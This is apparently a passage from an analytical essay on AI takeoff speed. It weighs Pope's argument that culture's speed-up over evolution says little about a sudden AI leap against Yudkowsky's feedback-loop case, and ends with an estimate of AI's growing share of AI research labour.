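So even with diminishing returns, faster researchers could have produced a runaway. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that the timetable would have changed, but the size of the change is much less certain. The formula assumes that researchers' thinking was the only limit, but chip-makers also had to build factories and wait for experiments. It also treats transistor counts as thinking speed. Hanson could fairly add that the exponent comes from the kind of economic research he recommends.

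Yudkowsky has a similar complaint about that research. Some economists assume that new ideas come from combining old ones, so that 100 ideas can form 161,700 groups of three. Their models use only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to work on them. Data that fit such a model support this conclusion but do not show that inventors combine ideas in threes. Likewise, the data support the exponent in the chip formula only for the kind of progress that human researchers made between 1971 and 2014.

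### Pope on culture and AI

Pope accepts that culture was faster than evolution, by his estimate about 100,000 times, but argues that the ratio is not evidence about AI. Before culture, brains did billions of steps of learning for each step of evolution, and almost all of what they learned was lost when the animals died. Culture was so fast because it preserved some of that learning.

On this argument, a similar leap in AI would require similar waste. A developer would have to run an outer process that made one small change to a learning system, let the system learn for billions of steps, and then delete the system. In practice, developers put most of their computing into training one large model. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 as much computing. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. In one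 well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer loop, but a later study got about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop.

Developers also train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing everything they learned would save about 11%. Each animal generation, by contrast, learns about as much as the last. If 100 generations could keep everything they learned, and none of it overlapped, they would have 100 times as much as one.

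This is a strong objection to applying culture's speed-up to AI. The title of Pope's essay goes further, saying that evolution provides "no evidence" for a sudden leap. But history does show that a bottleneck can delay a large improvement for hundreds of millions of years. Pope knows that AI training lacks this particular bottleneck, but it is harder to know whether it lacks all others, since a bottleneck is easiest to see after someone has removed it. One remaining bottleneck may be that what a model works out in a conversation usually doesn't change the model itself, so much of it is lost when the conversation ends, as much of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

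Yudkowsky's case does not depend on culture's ratio either. He argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that farming, science and computers all brought gains even though no one could enlarge or speed up the human brain, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms. That would be a new feedback loop rather than the repair of an old leak. Pope agrees that such loops could produce fast progress. He names two, AI systems doing AI research and AI systems gathering their own training data, but expects a smaller jump than culture caused.

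Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a later case for the first of these loops. It argues that once AI can do all AI research, better software could plausibly keep accelerating progress without any more computer hardware. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, sceptics think that better algorithms will become too hard to find or that researchers will run short of computing power for experiments. It says experts disagree mainly because there is little strong evidence.

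METR's estimate is some of the first evidence about this loop at a leading company. If Cotra is right that doubling the pace took about ten times as much effective labour, AI already supplies most of that labour at Anthropic, and progress is about twice as fast as before. As Pope expected, that is far below a factor of 100,000. But the estimate is early and the loop may still be speeding up, so the test of Pope's view is how the pace changes as AI takes over the remaining work.
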